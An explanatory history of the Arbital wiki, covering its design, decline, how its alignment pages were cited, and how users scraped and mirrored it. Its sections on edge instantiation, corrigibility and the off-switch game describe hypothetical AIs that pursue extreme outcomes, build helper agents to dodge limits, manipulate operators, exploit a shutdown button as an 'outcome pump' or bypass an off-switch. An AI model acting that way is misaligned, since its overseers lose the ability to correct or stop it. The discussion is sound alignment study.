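# Arbital after 2017: how its pages were cited, copied and moved to LessWrong

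## What Arbital was and what it left online in 2017

Arbital was a wiki-like website on which Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers explained mathematics and AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems that act as their makers intend. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had the idea for the site, and the programmer Alexei Andreev built it. They hoped it would be better than Wikipedia for readers who want to understand a subject rather than look up facts, and that it would later host online debate. Development stopped in 2017, but the pages stayed online. People kept citing them and also copied them, and in February 2025 the pages were imported into LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier writing.

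Most of the history comes from two LessWrong posts by Andreev, a short status report called *What's up with Arbital?* in spring 2017 and a much longer *Arbital postmortem* in January 2018. Andreev warned in the postmortem that the dates were fuzzy because most of the events had happened at least a year earlier, but Yudkowsky and the other two team members had reviewed the text.

### From explanations to discussion

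Yudkowsky first pitched the project around the summer of 2014, as software for mapping out knowledge. Andreev looked into earlier attempts, found that nearly all of them had failed, and declined. In early January 2015, Andreev still had no startup idea and reconsidered, partly because of Yudkowsky's track record. At worst, only Yudkowsky would use the tool, and that seemed acceptable to Andreev. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote all the code. The site's page about itself, *Arbital*, dates from 30 March 2015.

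By that summer the plan had five stages. The first was explanations. Each page would explain one concept, and the software would arrange pages in a sequence based on what the reader already knew. The later stages were, in order, debate, notifications, a rating system for pages and comments that users could not easily game, and karma, a rating of the users themselves. Yudkowsky described the design in a 55-page document. Andreev later guessed that the team had built perhaps 15% of the design.

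The founders most wanted to explain AI safety, but they reasoned that a site about it written mostly by Yudkowsky would never win general use. This is why Arbital, which people now consult mainly on alignment, also holds so much group theory. The founders opened a private beta to MIRI at the end of 2015. Around April 2016 Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined the team, which then turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. At the peak of this phase, about a dozen regular writers produced a few pages each week, and the site had between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of those readers came from an older guide to Bayes' theorem that Yudkowsky had written elsewhere.

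In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky, but it was already doing badly. The three full-time members had depended on Yudkowsky for decisions about features, and around the same time they began making those decisions themselves. They also had too few writers. Many people had said they wanted intuitive explanations of mathematics, but Andreev took a while to see that they wanted to read them, not write them. In a comment under the postmortem, one person the team had invited to contribute gave some reasons for the shortage. The commenter explained that a writer on a question-and-answer site helps a particular person and is thanked at once, while an Arbital writer had to imagine an abstract audience and trust that other people's pages before and after made sense.

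The team then skipped ahead to debate. In *Arbital as single conversational locus*, alexei and Eric B (2016) argued that LessWrong's decline had left its community without a common place to talk, and offered Arbital as the replacement. They expected LessWrong to eventually become an archive and Arbital its official successor, though Arbital's pages later moved to LessWrong instead. When they wrote this, they were running a closed beta and admitting people a few at a time.

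At the start of 2017 Andreev burned out, took a month off, and came back convinced that almost nobody who wanted better online debate would put effort into it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the existing plan, and after long discussion they left. Andreev carried on alone with "Arbital 2.0", a blogging platform with a new codebase, and gave it up at the end of the year. In January 2018 Andreev was closing the company and handing its software and intellectual property to MIRI.

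Andreev and Yudkowsky explained Arbital's failure differently. Andreev mainly regretted not going after users much earlier. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the team never implemented the incentives for writers that were part of the full design, and that none of the versions it did build had seemed to him likely to attract many users. Both accounts can be true, since the version that failed lacked those incentives. In the postmortem, Andreev gave exhaustion and a lack of momentum as the reasons for ending the project. Money is a less likely cause than some summaries suggest. According to an AI-generated abstract of the postmortem in an online bibliography, the project ended once it had spent its $300,000, but Andreev did not write that.

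### The parts of an Arbital page

An Arbital page normally explained one concept in one to five screens, according to Arbital's *Style guidelines*. Writers could link to a page that did not exist yet, and the link appeared in red to show readers that somebody should write the page.

Every page had a page ID, a short code such as 45, and an alias, a readable word such as "corrigibility". As Arbital's help page for editors explains, the software replaced every alias in a page's text with the matching ID when an author saved the page, and changed the IDs back to aliases when someone opened it for editing. An author could therefore rename a page without breaking links from other Arbital pages. The software did not convert links in outside papers or blog posts, so the ID was safer to cite there. The server also kept earlier versions of each page, which readers could compare in a history tab.

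A lens was an alternative version of a page, shown as a tab beside the main text. Andreev (2015) gave the example of derivatives in *Arbital features*. The main page might define them through limits and formal notation, while a lens explained them with tangents and plenty of pictures. Each lens was a page with its own ID. Yudkowsky's introductory dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, was a lens on the page of that name. A link to the dialogue had to include the lens's ID after the main page's alias, or it would lead to a different text.

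A page's summaries were short texts that popped up when a reader held the cursor over a link to that page. A page could have several, and the pop-up also offered the summaries of the page's lenses.

Arbital organized its pages mainly by parent-child relationships and by prerequisites, which it called requisites. A child page covered an essential component of its parent, as a page on addition would for arithmetic, and could have several parents. Tags marked looser connections. Requisites listed what a reader had to understand beforehand. Readers could mark a page as understood, and the software took that into account elsewhere on the site. A learning path was a sequence of pages assembled on this basis to teach one concept. The team spent a long time on this system, much of it on making a set of about 30 pages work together, and Andreev admitted that it was hard to test because the site had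 too little dense content.

Readers could respond to a page in several ways:

- A like meant that the page did its job well, whatever the reader thought of its conclusion. Likes raised a page in search results.
- A claim was a page that stated a proposition, on which readers could record a probability or a degree of agreement. Writers could reuse the same claim in several posts, so that the votes collected in one place.
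- Comments came in two tiers, top-level remarks and replies, and a reader could attach one to a particular passage. By 2017 most visitors could only propose a comment, which the owner of the page then had to approve. Andreev conceded that the team had worried about trolls too early.

### What people had written by the end

Yudkowsky was among the most prolific contributors. The LessWrong team later estimated that he wrote about a quarter of a million words, mostly on subjects related to alignment. Many of these pages name and describe one way an AI design might go wrong. "Edge instantiation", for example, is about an AI that is told to make people happy and fills the universe with the smallest objects capable of happiness. "Nearest unblocked strategy" covers what happens after a designer patches an AI's preferences to rule out one bad solution. Other pages describe proposals, such as coherent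 extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

Arbital's two showpieces were guides to Bayes' rule and logarithms. Yudkowsky wrote the guide to Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief in light of new evidence, and the team tuned it over several months to keep readers from leaving. Andreev reported that lots of people loved it, but he could not tell whether Arbital's format had helped or whether Yudkowsky simply wrote well. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the guide to logarithms and a number of the separate pages on Bayes' rule, so anyone who cites one of those pages should check who wrote it and not assume it was Yudkowsky. A page may also have more than one contributor. The stored record of the *Arbital* page, for example, has separate fields for the page's creator and the person who made the current edit, who may be different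 people.

The volunteers' mathematics pages cover a broad range of topics and are uneven in quality. Arbital's list of its pages by likes credits Patrick Stevens with pages on group theory, Adele Lopez with pages on vectors and geometric algebra, and Kevin Clancy with pages on ordered sets. Anyone could propose edits to any page in the mathematics section. In the status post, Andreev singled out the abstract algebra pages as decent. The list also includes a placeholder for an unwritten learning path, a test page full of random typing, and a quality label for pages that were mostly complete but had not yet had detailed feedback from their intended readers.

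Arbital also hosted writing that was never meant as reference text. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had a blog there on "AI control", with first-person posts about ideas still in progress. Soares kept copies of posts from a personal blog there. The discussion phase left claims on many subjects, including whether a colony off Earth would protect humanity better than disaster shelters on Earth. A link to Arbital can therefore lead to a considered definition, a volunteer's draft, a blog post or a proposition put up for a vote, and readers can't tell which from the address alone.

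A commenter on the status post noted that Arbital's content was under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA. This licence lets anyone copy and adapt a text if they credit it and keep the same terms, which made it much easier to rescue the pages later. The software had no such licence, and Andreev declined to release it while he was still trying to build a business on something similar, though in January 2018 he thought a release was likely.

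### How the site declined

Arbital was already slow while people were still working on it. In spring 2017 Andreev told a reader who had found two index pages blank that they might take up to 30 seconds to load. Another reader, with a fast computer, described waiting about ten seconds on an empty page, then perhaps ten more while the browser froze, before some text appeared. Andreev considered the underlying technology somewhat obsolete and the code overloaded with features nobody needed, and adding anything to the old site was a low priority for him.

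Still, the site worked, and when one reader recalled being unable to create an account, Andreev replied that registration was now working. Yudkowsky was still writing alignment pages and relied heavily on features that only Arbital had. Andreev therefore thought it "pretty certain" that the platform would survive, and expected MIRI to take it over if the company failed.

The effort to improve Arbital and find people for it ended in 2017. The team broke up early in the year, and the intended successor was defunct by December. Visitors could still read the site, and those with accounts could still edit it, but authors had stopped maintaining much of it.

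The technical failures came later, and the evidence for them is scattered. In June 2019 emmab published a copy of Arbital's pages and, in *Arbital Scrape V2*, called the site "unusably slow" and hard to search. Stevens commented there about having asked for a copy of the site's data around the middle of 2018 and been told it was too difficult. By 2024 the search function had broken. Oliver Habryka, who had worked at Arbital and by then ran LessWrong, wrote that restrictions on Google's hosting service made it very hard to repair. Gwern Branwen quotes him in *Proposal: Hybridizing Forums/Wikis* as saying that Arbital was going through "another round of slowly rotting away". "Another round" suggests that the site had broken down before and partly recovered, so how usable it was may have varied from month to month.

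By February 2025, Arbital's pages loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could register or log in. Registration and login must have failed after spring 2017, but more precise dates are not known. The loss of login mattered more for the text than the slow loading did, because authors could no longer correct mistakes they found on Arbital pages.

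## How unmaintained pages came to serve as definitions

People who write about AI alignment online often link a technical term to a page that explains it, and some kept linking to Arbital pages after development stopped in 2017. Academic papers more often cited earlier papers and essays for the same terms. The pages on the orthogonality thesis, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), edge instantiation and corrigibility help explain this difference. An earlier text had already defined three of these terms, and all four pages still contain their authors' notes about unfinished work.

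### Three definitions and where they came from

The orthogonality thesis concerns whether a highly intelligent agent must also have sensible or kind goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The weak form is only that such an agent exists somewhere among all possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special complication or defect, so any difficulty comes from the goal itself. The main example is an alien who offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of paperclips, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips should have none either. The thesis does not cover goals that are impossible whatever the reward, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

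The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "orthogonality thesis", according to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The reading list in EA Forum's *Orthogonality thesis* includes Bostrom's 2012 paper and a 2013 blog post by Yudkowsky. Arbital's version of the thesis is stronger than Bostrom's, which covers "more or less any level of intelligence". A commenter addressed by others as Paul, evidently Paul Christiano, pointed this out below the Arbital page and thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high. In another Arbital comment, *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) complained that people defended a version of the thesis that was true but useless, then applied one that was useful but implausible, and might not notice the switch.

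The page covers the arguments for the thesis much better than those against it. Two objections, that selection might favour some goals over others and that some goals might be much harder to build into an AI, appear only as notes marked "Todo". This hardly matters to someone who only needs the definition, but it makes the page a poor source for the state of the debate.

CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do if its makers are very confident that they can align it on a complicated target. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it, the AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's agreed. The page illustrates "extrapolated"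 with a friend who asks you for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you infer that your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. The examples for "coherent" are paperclips and pizza toppings. Nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people would still disagree about toppings, so the AI should leave those alone.

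The proposal dates from Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The Arbital page is a later and in places more cautious account, which Yudkowsky was still correcting in 2023. The page originally used Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which people with different values bargain over the outcome, to show that a small group who cared strongly about animals could protect them. In his addition, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw. In Bostrom's version, one participant chosen at random becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The others would then give up almost everything to avoid a 1% chance of hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator.

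The LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives 19 August 2023 as the date of the last update. At least one author could therefore still edit Arbital's text six years after development stopped, and login may have failed for established users only after that. "Frozen" is therefore not quite accurate for every page. Despite the update, the page still contains an old reminder to write four dialogues and split them into separate pages.

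Edge instantiation is the only one of the four terms that seems to have originated on Arbital. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* says that for most goals people might write down for an AI, the highest-scoring option will be an extreme that people find bizarre. The main example comes from Bill Hibbard's suggestion to give AIs the goal of making humans smile and train them on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Making each smile as small as possible produces the most smiles, so the AI need not be malicious to do this.

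A second example explains why the problem is hard to patch:

- An AI has instructions to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workplace because more water scores higher.
- Its designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other agents to move the water.
- The designer then gives the same full score to any outcome with at least four buckets of water in the cauldron. The AI keeps refilling it anyway, to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

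Parts of the concept of edge instantiation are older than the page. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay already had the smiley faces, and Arbital classes edge instantiation as a special case of what Bostrom called perverse instantiation. The name and the explanation of why simple patches fail appear to be new. One reader commented that they liked the concept and had not had a name for it before, which is slight evidence that the name was new.

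LessWrong's *Edge instantiation* page lists its last edit as 12 March 2016. The author writes that nobody knows how to formally define a "low impact" goal, adding "We're working on it", and later writes that MIRI has not found a solution to edge instantiation. Anyone quoting these remarks should include the 2016 date. Three headings also end in the placeholder "insert probability bar", where the author meant to let readers vote.

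### The corrigibility page and its gaps

By the definition in Arbital's *Corrigibility*, a corrigible agent does not interfere when people try to correct it, or to correct the mistakes they made in building it. Most goals give an agent a reason to interfere. An AI that collects stamps can foresee that it will end up with fewer stamps if its programmers make it want bottle caps instead, so its present goal counts against letting them do it. The page's fuller definition has four parts:

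- The agent has no preference or incentive to interfere when its programmers or operators try to modify, impede or stop it.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its operators, especially about anything that might lead them to modify it.
- It does not try to hide its thought processes from them.
- If it modifies itself, builds other agents or hands some of its thinking to outside systems, it wants the larger system to stay corrigible. An agent with no preference for doing any of these things also qualifies.

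Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors had already defined corrigibility differently in a 2015 paper. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", which is more than not interfering. In the 2015 paper, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts, a corrigible agent also tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break. Arbital assigns repair to a stronger form of corrigibility and deliberately leaves it out of the main definition, because people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown. An AI that ignored a broken shutdown button could therefore be corrigible by Arbital's definition but not by the paper's, so a writer who cites both should choose between them on this point.

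The page also argues against trying to solve the problem by leaving the AI uncertain about its own goal, so that it treats people's objections as information. For example, an AI that tries to maximize human happiness might have narrowed the meaning of happiness to two hypotheses, that a certain opiate gives people the greatest pleasure or that a certain stimulant does. If it gives people opiates and they resist, it may take this as evidence for the other hypothesis and switch to stimulants. But it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off, because on both hypotheses it ought to be drugging people. It is uncertain only about which hypothesis is right, when both are wrong. A corrigible agent would have to allow for the possibility that its makers made a mistake when they decided how it should learn its goal.

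Penalties for bad behaviour don't work well either, according to the page. An AI with much to gain from manipulating its operators would look for something that had the same effect but didn't technically count as manipulation.

The largest gap is in the section on utility indifference, a method for making an AI indifferent to whether people press its shutdown button. The section opens with the note "explain utility indifference", which nobody ever replaced with an explanation. In the few sentences that follow, the author wrote that the AI behaves as if the probability of someone pressing the button were fixed, so it does not try to change that probability. The author also warned that the AI will use the button as an "outcome pump", an imaginary machine that makes a chosen event happen however unlikely it is. For example, an AI that believed in a fixed 1% chance of a press could arrange for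 someone to press the button unless it won a lottery. It would then conclude that it was 99% likely to win.

A reader disputed this account in the comments, saying that the AI behaves as if it were certain the button will do nothing, for instance because it is confident that a particular quantum coin will come up heads, so it doesn't bother to disable or protect the button. The difference matters because an AI of this kind has no fixed probability of a press to exploit, and the lottery trick would not work on its beliefs. It would also have no reason to repair the button, which the 2015 paper describes as desirable. The passage stayed the same, and LessWrong's copy of the page still had the placeholder after an edit in March 2025.

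Arbital had a separate page on utility indifference, listed as a child of the corrigibility page, and it is the better page to cite for the method. Other parts of the corrigibility page are in the wrong place. The author marked three entries under "open problems" as belonging to another topic, limited AI.

Later writers added a good deal on corrigibility elsewhere. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a very short LessWrong post, "Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag", which reads as a challenge to produce an encyclopedia entry. It drew at least 70 comments. In June 2024 Max Harms published "Existing Writing on Corrigibility", a review that LessWrong estimates takes 106 minutes to read, as part of a series proposing corrigibility as an AI's only target. LessWrong lists both posts below its copy of the Arbital text. Researchers have begun to cite this newer work. *Corrigibility as a Singular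 Target* (2025) cites three of Harms's 2024 posts and a 2022 post by Yudkowsky, alongside the 2015 paper.

### Links and arguments on forums

Writers who linked to Arbital did not always use its definition. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) linked the word to the Arbital page but used it "in the broadest possible sense". Christiano wanted AI systems that would help people find and correct their own mistakes, stay informed, clarify their preferences and remain in control of their resources. Arbital had left out this kind of active help. Christiano also argued that corrigibility is a broad target, because an AI that is roughly corrigible will want to become more so. The linked page described a narrower concept and was more pessimistic.

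The post reappeared on LessWrong in November 2018 with the link still in it. Dozens of later posts and comments refer to it, the latest from July 2026, so some readers have probably reached the Arbital page indirectly. The post discusses Arbital's page on the "hard problem of corrigibility", the search for one simple principle behind all corrigible behaviour. Even Christiano, who had a blog on Arbital, only assumed that Yudkowsky had written the page.

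Commenters also used the corrigibility page as an authority in disputes. Under *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a 2023 post by Soares (So8res), one commenter insisted that corrigibility was a solved problem. The commenter argued that an AI that wants to serve human values, and knows that it does not fully understand them, will be eager to learn more and will accept correction. Another commenter disagreed and suggested reading the Arbital page, writing that the point of corrigibility is to make an AI safer when it has understood our values badly.

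The first commenter read the page and replied that an AI that gave zero probability to the truth about human values would be too poor a reasoner to do science, and so too weak to be a serious threat. The opponent answered that the page describes a design error in which the programmers leave the truth out of the AI's options from the start, so the AI need not have reasoned badly. The first commenter eventually decided that they were arguing about terminology, but still rejected the thought experiment. The page had given them a definition to argue over, but the opponent had to defend its example, which its author calls "overly simplistic".

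In 2025 a commenter under the LessWrong post *Why corrigibility is hard and important* used Arbital as evidence of what MIRI believes. The commenter quoted a prediction from an Arbital page on "big-picture strategic awareness" that an AI will by default want to prevent its own shutdown once it understands that it is an AI running on a computer. To the commenter, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have that understanding without the predicted behaviour. Another commenter objected that a model which really understood its situation would see that breaking into Anthropic's systems was a bad plan, and would not try. The first commenter gave no link to the page because Arbital "seems largely broken", although LessWrong had imported the pages months earlier. The quoted page was a fair source for testing an old prediction, but it is weaker evidence of what MIRI thought in 2025.

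### Citations in papers

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) formally cites Arbital. The reference entry has "Arbital" in place of an author, "n.d." for the date, the title "Problem of fully updated deference" and an access date of 15 August 2024. The cited page is a child of Arbital's corrigibility page and is about why moral uncertainty does not stop an AI from defending its off-switch.

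The paper reaches a related result. In an earlier model, an AI that is unsure what a rational human wants does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off. Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In one example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows only which version the deletion code is for. Version 2.0 code crashes the older system, for a payoff of −5, while version 1.0 code fails on the newer one without crashing it, for a payoff of −1. If the AI always asks first, the expected payoff is 1. If it runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. An AI that completely shares the human's interests can therefore still have a reason to bypass the off-switch.

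For the word "corrigible", however, the same authors cited the 2015 paper. Other recent papers also cite the earlier source where there is one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) credits corrigibility to the 2015 paper and the orthogonality thesis to Bostrom. *Position* (2026), *Positive Alignment* (2026) and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) all cite the 2004 essay for CEV. The last of these lists four works by Yudkowsky alone, none of them from Arbital. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) may be an exception. It credits the term "Vingean uncertainty", for the difficulty of predicting an agent smarter than oneself, to "Yudkowsky, 2015", which is probably Arbital's "Vingean uncertainty" page.

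Citing the earlier source credits the right people but can leave out later thinking. *Positive Alignment* departs from CEV partly because human flourishing may not extrapolate to a single coherent endpoint. Arbital has a section on this worry, which answers that the AI should leave alone the matters on which people's wishes diverge. Someone who reads only the 2004 essay will also miss Yudkowsky's 2023 correction.

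### Whether the pages were canonical

These pages may not have been read widely enough to be called canonical. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, written by the people who later curated them for LessWrong, says that most of the content had not found as many readers as its quality deserved, perhaps because the platform never took off. It also counts corrigibility among the well-known ideas. That idea could be well known even if few people had read its Arbital page, because people could learn it from the 2015 paper, from Christiano or from arguments on forums. The number of links to Arbital is not known, and it would not show how many people followed them.

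The curators put the pages on orthogonality, CEV and corrigibility in the first tier of their reading list. They put edge instantiation, the page with the best claim to be an original source, in the second tier, which is for pages that are less accessible or of less general interest.

The corrigibility page did not fix the meaning of its term either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* proposes a narrower requirement, that an AI should not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, and allows the AI to encourage such requests when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. Usage has also become looser. In a LessWrong post on the document that Anthropic wrote to shape Claude's character, Zack M. Davis (2026) observed that the document uses "corrigibility" for an AI's deference to human judgement in general. He described this as a behaviour that developers hope to train, whereas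 the formal property would take a conceptual breakthrough. The Arbital pages were therefore only loosely canonical, since some LessWrong users treated them as the standard explanation but researchers usually took their definitions from elsewhere.

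## How readers copied the site and kept it readable

By 2019, readers could no longer count on Arbital's pages to open. In June of that year, a few LessWrong users published copies that did. They had no official export to work from. Most of what they published came from one scrape by emmab, who ran a program that downloaded the site's pages.

### Three weeks in June 2019

emmab announced the first scrape on LessWrong on 6 June 2019, according to GreaterWrong's archive of LessWrong posts. It consisted of plain HTML files, the format that web browsers display, so people could download the whole set and read it offline. The one extra was MathJax, a program that draws formulas in a browser. emmab also put the files online through GitHub, a service for sharing code, for anyone who did not want the download.

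Patrick Stevens had asked the Arbital team for a copy of the data, but they turned him down because it was too difficult. He had not bothered to scrape the site himself and was glad that somebody finally had. The refusal is a little surprising, because Arbital had a help page called "Arbital archive", described as "An archive of all public content on Arbital!" It is unclear whether that page ever offered a working download.

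Another commenter was already building something similar, and emmab offered to hold back the scraping program in case the other one turned out better. Someone else remembered that Said Achmiz, a LessWrong user, had wanted to host a static version of Arbital, with pre-built pages that a server sends unchanged. Achmiz's mirror, or copy of the site, went up at obormot.net. The exact date is unknown, but it was probably before the second scrape, because the host later reported having "updated" the mirror with the new files.

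That second scrape, *Arbital Scrape V2*, came out on 25 June. Three days later, according to GreaterWrong's archive, a user named clone of saturn posted "GreaterWrong Arbital Viewer", which linked to a new part of GreaterWrong for reading Arbital. GreaterWrong is an alternative way to read LessWrong, maintained independently by clone of saturn and Achmiz, according to Bloom's *GreaterWrong Meta*. The viewer apparently used emmab's files too. On the day it appeared, a commenter noted that people could see the new version of the scrape on GreaterWrong.

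### How the second scrape worked

Arbital supplied a page's contents as JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The JSON held what the author had typed, in Arbital's own markup. In the JSON for Arbital's page about itself, one link reads "[14q number of useful features]". Here 14q is the ID of the linked page, and the rest is the text readers click on. A browser can't turn this into a link, so a usable copy needed a program to translate the markup.

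The second scrape was made in these steps:

1. emmab's program downloaded the raw JSON and saved it.
2. It generated HTML pages from the saved files, without contacting Arbital again.
3. While doing so, it turned Arbital's links into links between the copied pages and formatted the formulas for MathJax.
4. emmab included pages missing from the first scrape and a few interactive demonstrations.
5. emmab then disabled the download with a single extra line of code, so anyone who ran the program would only regenerate the HTML.

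emmab downloaded the pages and converted them in separate steps, so a formatting mistake could be fixed and every page rebuilt without downloading them again. Other people could also use the raw files to make a better conversion. The host of the mirror switched to the new files and confirmed that the repairs had worked, at least for the formulas.

emmab disabled the download because everyone who ran the original program would have requested the whole site again from a server that was already slow. emmab asked people not to do that "without good reason", and kept the code off GitHub for the same purpose, though it was in the zip file with the pages. Some readers voted this comment down, and emmab offered to reconsider.

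A commenter then asked for a licence on the scraping program, and emmab chose the MIT licence and the Unlicense, which both permit almost any use. Later, emmab put the code on GitHub after all, "now that I know arbital's license", but didn't name that licence or explain why it had delayed the upload. emmab may have waited because the upload would include Arbital's text, which emmab needed permission to republish.

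Arbital had a help page, "Arbital content license", about the licence for its text. If that licence was CC BY-SA, as the commenter on the 2017 status post wrote, anyone who met its conditions could publish a copy without the company's consent. The obormot.net copy of "Solomonoff induction" gives the required credit at the top, with the page's original address, its author, and the dates it was created and last updated.

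### The missing dialogue

The first scrape lacked at least one substantial text, Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction. The dialogue was a lens, and the main page beside it is very short. *Solomonoff induction* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a predictor with infinite computing power that considers every computable way of forecasting a sequence. The predictor gives simpler ways more weight at the start, then adjusts the weights as data come in.

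Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* lens is a dialogue that takes about an hour to read. Blaine, an enthusiast, explains the theory to Ashley, a sceptical computer scientist, and begins with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in the 1830s that no machine could ever play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly, and in 1997 a real computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion. Blaine concedes that Shannon's method was impractical, but thinks Shannon, unlike Poe, understood the problem. Solomonoff induction is supposed to offer the same kind of understanding of how to learn from evidence.

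The main page calls Solomonoff induction "a kind of perfect or rational ideal" for predicting sequences, but it omits a reservation that appears late in the dialogue. There, Ashley objects that a system might learn to run programs that reason well without itself being a full account of good reasoning. She points out that natural selection produced human beings, but population genetics does not explain how intelligence works. Blaine agrees after a long pause. Anyone who relied on the first scrape would have seen the main page's description without this objection.

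A reader reported under emmab's post that the dialogue was missing from the copy. The same reader had tried the dialogue's address on Arbital and got an error. A second reader confirmed that it was missing, and somebody later posted a reminder. On 28 June the first reader noted that the new scrape included it.

emmab did not explain the omission. The likeliest cause is the way Arbital addressed lenses, by adding an ID (here 1hh) to the main page's alias. A program that collected one text per alias would have skipped the dialogue. Nothing in the copy would have looked wrong, because there was a complete page with the right title. The reader noticed only because they already knew the dialogue. The second scrape may have similar gaps among lenses that fewer people remembered.

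Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction is now fairly safe from being lost. A LessWrong user posted an excerpt, wishing they had come across it there earlier, and the whole dialogue appeared on LessWrong on 4 March 2021 as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*.

### Choosing between the copies

All three copies from June 2019 were still online in 2026: emmab's GitHub version in March, the obormot.net mirror in June and the GreaterWrong viewer in August. Readers can also try the Wayback Machine, a public web archive that stores dated copies of single pages, called snapshots.

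| Copy | Age of the text | Ways to find a page | Lenses | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emmab's second scrape | June 2019 | Search the downloaded files | Included, after the first scrape missed at least one | Nobody needs to, once downloaded |
| obormot.net mirror | June 2019 | Indexes, including one by likes | Separate entries in the index | Said Achmiz |
| GreaterWrong viewer | Probably June 2019 | A tree of parent and child pages | Separate pages, with no tabs to choose from | clone of saturn and Said Achmiz |
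| Wayback snapshot | The date of the snapshot | The page's original address | Each needs its own snapshot | The Internet Archive |

Yudkowsky was still correcting the page on coherent extrapolated volition in 2023, four years after emmab's download, so the 2019 files lack that correction. The viewer lacks it too if it still uses those files. For most pages the age of the copy makes no difference, because their authors had long since stopped editing.

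The mirror is useful for checking who wrote a page and what readers said about it. Its Arbital index lists a name beside each page, and "Corrigibility" is listed under Nate Soares, not Yudkowsky. Soares may not be the author, though, because the index is headed "By Editor" and may show whoever edited the page last. In the comments below the short page on Solomonoff induction, one reader asks whether anyone has evidence that the memory a program uses is the right measure of its simplicity. Another replies that the theory measures the program's length, not the memory it needs to run. The exchange is a useful addition to the article because the first reader had picked up the mistaken idea from discussions elsewhere and thought other learners would too.

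Some of the mirror's pages still contain raw markup. In Arbital's announcement of its move into discussion, "[toc:]" appears where the software would have inserted a table of contents, and "%%note:" marks the start of a pop-up note. The index entry for a post on consciousness research ends with three codes such as "[claim([6xd])]", where Arbital would have displayed claims for readers to vote on. The leftover markup is ugly but does little harm to an ordinary explanation. It is a bigger problem in posts from the discussion phase, where the claims were part of the argument.

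Nobody trimmed the collection, so the index includes notes from office hours that Yudkowsky held in April 2016 and a list of features he wanted fixed. That helps a historian of the site, but someone looking for a definition will have to ignore a fair amount of the collection.

GreaterWrong's viewer is more comfortable to read. GreaterWrong emphasizes speed and usability, and one LessWrong user remarked in 2025 that the viewer had none of the original site's loading problems. Its front page lists Arbital's pages under their parents, so pages with several parents, such as the label "Out of date", appear several times. The tree also preserves the descriptions of labels that Arbital's editors used to warn readers. For instance, an "opinion page" presents one position and is not necessarily balanced, and a "seed" is an outline that is not much use to anyone but authors.

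Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to the remark about loading times that the viewer lacked a large fraction of Arbital's features, including the controls for choosing between lenses, the claims with probabilities and many smaller parts of the interface. Habryka was still very glad to have had it online and thought it a really good resource to link to. The viewer suits this use because a person who follows a link usually wants one explanation, and the viewer shows it quickly.

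One commenter on the first scrape guessed that Arbital's lost features had never added more than about 30% to the value the same text would have had in an existing format. That seems about right for a page like the one on edge instantiation, which is a single essay, but too low for the guide to Bayes' rule, where the software chose a sequence of pages to suit the reader.

The copies are also not all independent. Achmiz hosts one and helps maintain another, and both probably come from the same download. If Achmiz gave up both, the GitHub version and any copies saved on people's own computers would remain. It is safer for anyone who depends heavily on Arbital's text to keep the downloaded files.

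Wayback snapshots are the only copies that can show how a page looked on different dates, but some may be blank. The long blank wait on the live site suggests that the browser opened a frame first and fetched the JSON afterwards. A snapshot that captured the frame without the JSON would have no text, even though the archive lists it as a saved page, so it is worth opening a snapshot to check that the text appears before citing it.

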